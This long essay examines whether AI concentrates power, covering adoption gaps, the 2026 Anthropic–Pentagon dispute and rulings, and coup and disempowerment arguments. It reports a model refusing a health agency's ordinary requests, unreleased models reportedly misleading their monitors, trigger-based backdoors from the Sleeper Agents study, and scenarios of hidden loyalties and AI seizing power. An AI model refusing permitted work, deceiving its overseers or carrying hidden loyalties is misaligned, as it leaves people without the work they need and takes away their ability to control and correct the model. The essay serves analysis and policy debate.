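AI cannot help people who do not use it, and use differs greatly between countries. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code), compared with 14% in the global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, and the United States had 28%. These estimates are rough because they are based on adjusted data from Microsoft's own products. Eurostat, which surveyed people directly, found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used such tools in 2025,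 ranging from 48% in Denmark to 18% in Romania.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is growing by some measures but not others. By Microsoft's figures, the gap between the Global North and South grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025, but use rose by about 8% in both. OpenAI's researchers found that in May 2025 the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. A country that starts with very few users can grow faster than a rich one and still fall further behind in absolute terms.

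AI use differs by education within countries too. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The surveys count someone who once asked for a recipe the same as someone who programs with AI all day. Among users of Anthropic's programming agent whose jobs the company could infer, people in computing and mathematics were the largest group. The fastest-growing groups outside software were managers, salespeople and lawyers, which suggests that programming with AI is spreading first among other well-paid professionals.

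### The quick and the strong

Using a technology first can matter as much as having a lot of it. In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017), the American security expert Bruce Schneier argued that hackers, criminals and dissidents usually adopt a technology first because they are more nimble. Governments and big companies adopt it later but have "more raw power to magnify" with it. On the early internet, dissidents could organise and get round censorship. Governments later used the same network for surveillance and propaganda.

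Schneier thought in 2017 that the strong were winning, because a few companies controlled more and more of the internet. He expected the balance to shift again and suggested that newer technology might favour the quick within 20 years.

AI has helped people who act quickly in computer security. Finding a weakness in a well-defended system used to take a rare specialist, but AI models can now do much of that work for people with little training. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find and repair as many as possible. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but these safeguards are imperfect. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the kind of sensitive information that safeguards are meant to restrict.

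A large software company can use the same abilities for defence, by running an AI model on its own code and repairing the flaws before anyone else finds them. It can also pay for far more computing time than a small criminal group, and may get the strongest models before the public does. A town hospital with two computer technicians is much worse off, because it may take months to install a repair that already exists.

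Successful attackers, like scammers, rarely gain authority over anyone, so AI could let many more people do serious damage without bringing any of them much closer to ruling. It may also make the public more willing to let governments or large companies control the tools.

### Having a skill and having a supplier

People who can produce programs only through an AI company's model may lose that ability overnight if the company raises its prices or closes their accounts, whereas a trained programmer would still know how to program.

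Some workers do keep part of what they gain from AI when they lose access to it. When the support assistant in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues broke down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they first had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. By contrast, in an experiment that Shen and Tamkin cite, management consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not after they lost access to it. The experimenters compared AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer strong only while it is on. Support agents repeatedly saw similar problems alongside good answers, which may explain why they retained more.

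Skilled people are becoming dependent on AI too. In METR's 2026 survey, the median technical worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and an AI model had estimated the salaries. But it is consistent with the refusal of the developers who would not join a trial that took their tools away.

By Emerson's reasoning, an AI company has little power over customers who can easily go elsewhere, even if they depend on AI. Several companies sell models that can write good programs, and people can download others and run them on their own machines, though the larger ones need expensive hardware. A programmer who needs AI every day can therefore change suppliers in an afternoon. This protection would weaken if one company moved far ahead of the others, or if the leading companies acted together.

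AI can also raise workers' output without giving them more bargaining power with their employer. A new support agent who performs like a veteran with an AI assistant is no harder to replace, because the next recruit can use the same assistant. The veteran also becomes easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or overall hiring, but they noted that employers might respond by hiring more novices or by building systems that need no agents.

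## AI companies and the US government in 2026

Few companies can build a good AI model, but several sell one, so customers can switch easily. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on sale. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. These companies might employ only about 20,000 technical staff, and governments increasingly want their models. If such skill brings political power, that power should have been visible in 2026, when the US government and some of these companies came into open conflict.

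### Computing power and unreleased models

Training a leading model takes a huge number of expensive chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines built for AI. Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of the computing power in these machines rose from 40% to 80%, while the share of governments and universities shrank. About 75% of the power was in the United States and 15% in China. These figures are rough because the data cover at most a fifth of the world's AI computing power. The physicists at Los Alamos never owned Oak Ridge or Hanford, the plants that made the uranium and plutonium for their bombs, but AI companies own the equivalent. However, most of the machines are within reach of American courts and police.

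Some developers let people download their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The leading open models are now Chinese and are still some months behind. That gap is shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb.

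These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models than the public can use. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and one of OpenAI's helped prove results on hundreds of mathematical problems. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did this, outsiders could not buy the best model or easily tell how far ahead its owner was, and the owner would lose sales that help pay for its chips. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a middle course, in which companies would offer their strongest systems only for business, science and mathematics.

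Axios's sources also doubted that the companies fully control these models. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Anthropic replied that not releasing a model does not make it safe, and that it may hold models back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

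### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the relationship broke down. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself.

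That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Together,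 these threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

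Trump and Hegseth argued that a private company was trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth said the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Their objection resembles the fear that a technical elite could rule. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to its rules. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

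Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He offered to help it move to another supplier and told officials that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. Anthropic held that a company may sell the government some services and refuse to sell it others.

### Who could switch Claude off

According to evidence before Lin that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, change a model after delivery or shut it down. Anthropic therefore had no technical control comparable to Terry Childs's passwords, and its limits on the military existed only in a contract.

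Anthropic's staff do have influence earlier, when they train the model. In 2025 Claude refused certain requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because of how Anthropic had set up the ordinary commercial version the agency was using. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The Pentagon's lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly build in limits beforehand.

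It is technically possible to train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Testers who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. The Pentagon tests models before using them, but it cannot test every possible prompt.

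Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic hid anything in Claude, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. Anthropic could sabotage a model without the buyer noticing, but so could the suppliers the Pentagon chose instead. This ability is more useful for making a tool fail than for governing with it.

### Two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The four-page memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin did not believe officials would write this to a company they really suspected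 of sabotage. Her ruling struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned the second law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They worried that a model with too many restrictions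 might stop working during a military operation.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on them in January. Hegseth acted only when the talks failed. Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions had existed for two years without trouble, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei refused the contract and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. The memo's complaints about the press are better evidence for Lin's view, while the deadline Hegseth set in February supports the majority's.

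Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not authorise the designation. At a hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could extend much further, perhaps to a logistics company that refused to send its workers into a war zone without protection.

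On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it.

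The dispute cost Anthropic business. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the designation. At least one partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, though outsiders can't easily check this. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies in wartime.

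### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center (2026), this was the publicly accessible version of the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from the market until 1 July. A company that sells to anyone with an internet connection cannot easily check each customer's nationality, so a ban on foreigners can end up cutting off all customers.

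The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department's own officials have said that potential access does not count. A person who could ask a model for dangerous information has not yet received any. The Biden administration had planned a separate export-control category for the weights of advanced models, but Trump's officials cancelled it in May 2025.

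Supporters of such an order can argue that a model able to find flaws in important software is dangerous from the day it goes on sale, and that the government must act before harm occurs. Anthropic itself agreed that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary and suggests that officials may have been continuing their feud with Anthropic.

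That suspicion weakened on 26 June, when OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of users whom the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default". As Lee (2026) observes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the restriction showed that the government was not singling Anthropic out. The feud may have made officials harsher towards Anthropic, but it cannot explain their treatment of OpenAI.

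### A voluntary framework

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a testing system. It told the security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A company may ask whether its unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify, and may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", and describes the secret test as a sound foundation for a proper system of review.

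The administration reportedly completed the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the system voluntary "in name only". An October analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, reached a similar view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that the order actually set up compulsory approval in advance.

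Writers for Just Security, a legal website, had predicted that courts would quickly block any compulsory licensing that had no basis in law. But the companies complied in June without waiting for a court to rule on the government's powers. One likely reason is that a leading model might be out of date before its maker won the right to sell it. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic waited 200 days, from 9 March to 25 September, for the appeals court's decision. AI companies also need the government's goodwill for contracts, foreign sales and permission to build data centres. Officials can therefore get their way with threats that may not be legal.

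RANE argues that holding back American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. Long delays may therefore also limit the government's power, by eventually leaving it with a smaller AI industry to control.

### Do the staff act together?

Stalin's engineers could not easily organise, and the physicists of 1949 disagreed with one another. AI researchers have much more freedom, can find new jobs quickly, and have sometimes acted as a group.

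In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

The staff of OpenAI had more immediate success in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days. OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff at once. But the employees were supporting their boss, many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A group that wanted to stop its employer from building something would not have these advantages.

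In 2026, 38 employees of leading AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Lin's court, arguing that the government's punishment of the company would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the appeals court, "in their personal capacities". They were defending a competitor in a dispute over restrictions on military use while OpenAI was taking over the work Anthropic had lost. Lin cited the 38 employees' brief in her ruling, but they were only about one in 500 of the estimated technical staff at frontier companies, and OpenAI kept its agreement.

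On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, but it does show that the company had the power to dismiss the researchers.

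Other employees have left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Resignations can attract public attention, but they leave the work to people with fewer objections, as Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did.

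Axios's report in November suggests that many more employees are worried. Some of its anonymous sources wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, responded that Americans should hear directly from these employees. If Congress invites them, they will be in much the same position as the physicists who lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy in 1945.

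Researchers who dislike an employer's decisions can also start their own company, if investors will pay for the chips. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. This is the clearest example in the AI industry of technical skill leading to control of a technology. Very few people can do the same, because each new generation of models has needed more computing power. Anthropic's founders now have their own employees and have sold shares to the public.

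### What founders want

Founders have a better chance than their staff of using a company for political ends, so it matters whether founders agree with one another. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies. Most were Democrats. They supported higher taxes on the rich and government programmes for the poor about as strongly as other Democrats did, but were much more hostile to regulation and trade unions.

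Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford students and found similar views among those studying computer science, who did not yet have companies to protect. This suggests that founders' opposition to regulation comes partly from their values, not only from their financial interests. But the survey of founders is almost a decade old and covers all kinds of technology companies, so it cannot show how the heads of AI companies think now. Several famous founders, including Musk, supported Trump in 2024.

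AI companies, their leaders and their investors now fund opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. These sums can influence elections, but the donors still have to persuade voters and politicians, like any other lobby.

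### Who got their way

| Conflict | Sides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google staff against managers | Staff won, but the Pentagon went elsewhere |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI staff against the board | Staff won |
| Terms for military use, 2026 | Pentagon against Anthropic | Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work |
| Ban on Anthropic beyond defence work, 2026 | Government against Anthropic | Anthropic has won so far |
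| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government against Anthropic | Government won, for 19 days |
| Release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government against OpenAI | Government won |
| Dismissal of three researchers, October 2026 | OpenAI against its staff | OpenAI won |

The table includes only conflicts that became public. It would leave out any case where a company quietly persuaded officials or an official dropped a plan after a phone call. Because lobbying works best in private, the table probably makes companies look weaker than they are.

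In its one clear victory over the government, Anthropic had the law on its side and depended on a judge to enforce it. Hegseth could drop the company because he had other suppliers, which is consistent with Emerson's equation.

The government found Mythos harder to give up. Anthropic announced the first version of this model, for defensive work in computer security, on 7 April 2026, about five weeks after Trump had told agencies to stop using its products. On 17 April, Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun to use it. Anthropic had gained access to the White House because agencies especially wanted the model, but the Pentagon's designation under the second law stayed in force.

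## The argument that AI lets a small group rule

In the conflicts of 2026, both the Pentagon and the AI companies depended on people who could refuse them. The Pentagon needed a company that would sell it a model on its terms, and the companies needed enough researchers to stay and build the next one. Some writers on AI expect this dependence to end. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controlled the machines could manage without those people.

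### The steps of the argument

The full argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every ruler has needed soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse, desert or rebel, so a ruler has to keep enough of them content.
3. AI systems and robots will be able to do their work, and governments and companies will use them for it.
4. The AI will obey whoever controls it.
5. A small group will control AI so much stronger than anyone else's that no rival can stop it.
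6. That group will therefore be able to rule everyone else, and nobody will be able to remove it.

The claims about what rulers need are mostly historical. Pizarro could not have held Peru without native allies, and Britain left India soon after it could no longer count on its soldiers there. Critics usually accept these claims and dispute the ones about AI, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. A general with an obedient robot army could not rule a country in which ten other generals had one too, and if his robots could fight but not farm, he would still have to keep farmers at work.

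### Drexler, Kaczynski and Joy

Eric Drexler made a version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom and copy themselves. He observed that most people in most countries are workers, future workers or people raising future workers, and that a state with such machines would not need their labour. He thought that rulers had wanted to control their people because they needed them, and that without this need a state could "simply discard people". He expected advanced AI to replace engineers, scientists and administrators too, and perhaps even leaders.

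The best-known version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the next page. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, but Joy admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

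Kaczynski imagined a future in which machines could do everything better than people. If people kept control of the machines, he wrote, a "tiny elite" would control the large systems, as it already did. But this elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might kill the masses, and a humane one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep them fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, a life he compared to that of domestic animals.

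He also considered what would happen if people handed decisions to the machines. He expected the machines to gain control without revolting. People would let them decide more and more because the results were better, until nobody could run the system without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski assumed the elite would act together and did not explain how it would deal with a rival elite, or with an army that was still human. Joy was more worried about power spreading too widely. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants, but he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to let individuals cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

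### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, is the most detailed version of the argument. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI for work that used to need many people.

Davidson and his colleagues were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also run robots. No such AI existed when they wrote. They estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy could work day and night all year, about five times the hours of a full-time worker, so together the copies would do the work of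 5 to 50 billion people, compared with fewer than 4 billion workers in the world.

Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials, because they already have authority over AI or armies. One danger is that AI could be openly loyal to such a leader. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, partly because they expect one another to refuse. But if an army hurriedly buys robots and tells them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

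AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive might order AI systems to build the next generation so that it secretly served him. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until systems that the government or the army relied on had it too. Anthropic's sleeper agents were an early example of hidden behaviour. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, but expected later versions to be much harder to detect.

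Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. They could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign against the institutions that limit them. Companies have good reasons not to sell a model that is expert at hacking, but a chief executive or president could demand access to it that employees and the public lack.

Forethought's main scenario combines all these dangers. In 2030 the US government moves the development of advanced AI into a single programme, Project Prometheus, under the fictional official Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. No outside organisation is advanced enough to detect it. The military installs the models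 in its drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves has a government appointment, a monopoly and enormous computing power before he begins to plot. His story explains how someone with great authority could get rid of the people above him. A group of brilliant engineers without that authority would find it much harder.

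### Safeguards, and what 2026 did to them

Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help stage coups or build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Independent auditors would search for such loyalties in models, training data and code. Company security would have to work even against the chief executive. Armies would buy AI from several developers, and no individual would command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Governments would avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers made it necessary.

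A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his colleagues reply that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance, so removing that chance may prevent most attempts. They also hope that powerful people who do not know which of them would win will prefer rules that stop everyone. But a leader who feared losing might instead put allies in charge of the AI companies first.

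The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested one of the proposals. Forethought had recommended writing limits into the contracts between AI companies and governments, because a government cannot change a contract by itself. In 2026 the Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms, so it made a deal with OpenAI instead. Buying from several developers protects an army against a hidden loyalty in one company's models, but also lets the army easily drop a company that insists on limits.

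### How many people AI would have to replace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a new AI ability takes a long time to change the economy, because companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. If they are right, a ruler who hoped to do without workers might have to wait decades.

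The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed. Programmers did adopt AI quickly, and METR found that developers refused to do half their tasks without it. But a programmer can adopt a new model in a few minutes, while a port has to buy cranes and retrain its staff first.

Someone planning a coup needs only one army to adopt AI, not the whole economy, and armies are under pressure to keep up with foreign rivals. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new ability without reorganising anything.

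Staying in power would take much more automation. Billions of AI systems in data centres cannot unload a ship or repair a power line. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, running 100,000 robots around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year, which a rich country could easily afford. But Davidson and his colleagues accept that robots as capable as people at every task would require significant technical progress. Somebody would also have to build the factories to make them and the power stations to run them.

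Until that happens, a group with robot soldiers and human farmers would still need its subjects, as the Hima of Ankole did, and those subjects could hurt it by striking. They might not strike, since people under an occupying army mostly carry on with their jobs. Meanwhile, the group could go on automating, and Forethought fears that it would eventually replace even the allies who helped it to power.

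### Whether rivals could keep up

A group could not easily dominate a country if its opponents had equally good AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the main techniques for building AI are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They think other countries can match the leading models within months. Epoch AI's estimate that open models are three months behind closed ones supports this, at least for models on sale.

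*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why even a short lead might be enough. Suppose that two groups follow the same path and one is three months ahead. If their abilities double every 12 months, the leader always has 2<sup>3/12</sup>, or about 1.19 times, as much ability as the follower. But if AI speeds up its own development, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and the next 1.5. A formula that behaves like this is 24 / (24 − t), where t is the time in months. The leader's advantage is then (27 − t) / (24 − t):

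| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 |

The follower is three months behind throughout, but its disadvantage keeps growing. Real growth could not follow this formula for long, because the formula reaches infinity in month 24, and making chips, generating electricity and running experiments take time. People disagree about whether growth would accelerate for long enough to give the leader a decisive advantage before rivals copied or stole its work.

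Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, but that has not happened yet. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and the same three still lead.

However, access to the strongest models has become more exclusive. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to its own staff and selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix flaws in their systems before similar models spread. Forethought had recommended something similar for AI that is good at hacking. But Anthropic chose the partners, so a private company decided which institutions could protect themselves first.

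Attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands can thus concentrate power. In slides for a World Bank paper, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would concentrate power in both companies and governments. He would rather strengthen things that protect society against many kinds of shock, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Davidson and his colleagues object to a single national AI project for a similar reason, though they are more willing to restrict access to the most dangerous models.

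### Institutions and obedience

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but even attempted coups are rare in mature democracies. A general who surrounded the White House would still face Congress, the courts, the state governments and the rest of the army.

But institutions act through people. A judge's order has no effect unless officials carry it out. The employees of one small aid agency kept DOGE out of their building until US marshals came. An AI system in their place might have given DOGE access to the files. Forethought also notes that governments have legal powers they seldom use fully because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax office that can afford to audit only a few people each year might audit every one of the president's critics.

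AI might also refuse. Claude has turned down requests from a government agency, and companies could train models to reject an illegal order as a good soldier would. Much of Forethought's plan depends on such training, but it is hard to do well. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to have the law on their side, and officers may not trust a weapon that decides for itself whether an order is legal.

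In the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulation. If that reading survives, a company that trained military AI to refuse illegal orders might lose its defence work. However, a government would find it awkward to object in public to a model that refused to take part in a coup.

A ruler could also find that the AI had aims of its own. If his army consisted of systems that hid their reasoning, as some unreleased models reportedly do, he might fear it as much as his enemies would. Forethought replies that only obvious disobedience would deter him. If the systems hid their aims, he might trust them and attempt the coup. It could succeed until the AI took power for itself, which would end the small group's rule but leave everyone else no better off.

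### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also begin with rulers' dependence on people, but they describe a future in which nobody seizes power. They argue that people influence the economy and the state deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and striking, and simply by being needed. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. People have wages to spend, so companies mostly make things that people want.

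If AI did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of income, and companies would have less reason to serve people who live on wages. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that get much of their revenue from oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. If machines replaced soldiers, Andreski's military participation ratio would fall too, perhaps to almost zero.

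This outcome could arise even if nobody wants it. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision may lose to competitors that do not, and governments may fear falling behind their neighbours. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect workers. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

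In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little influence. In the worse one, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford basic necessities. Kaczynski had imagined a similar drift in his scenario where machines make the decisions.

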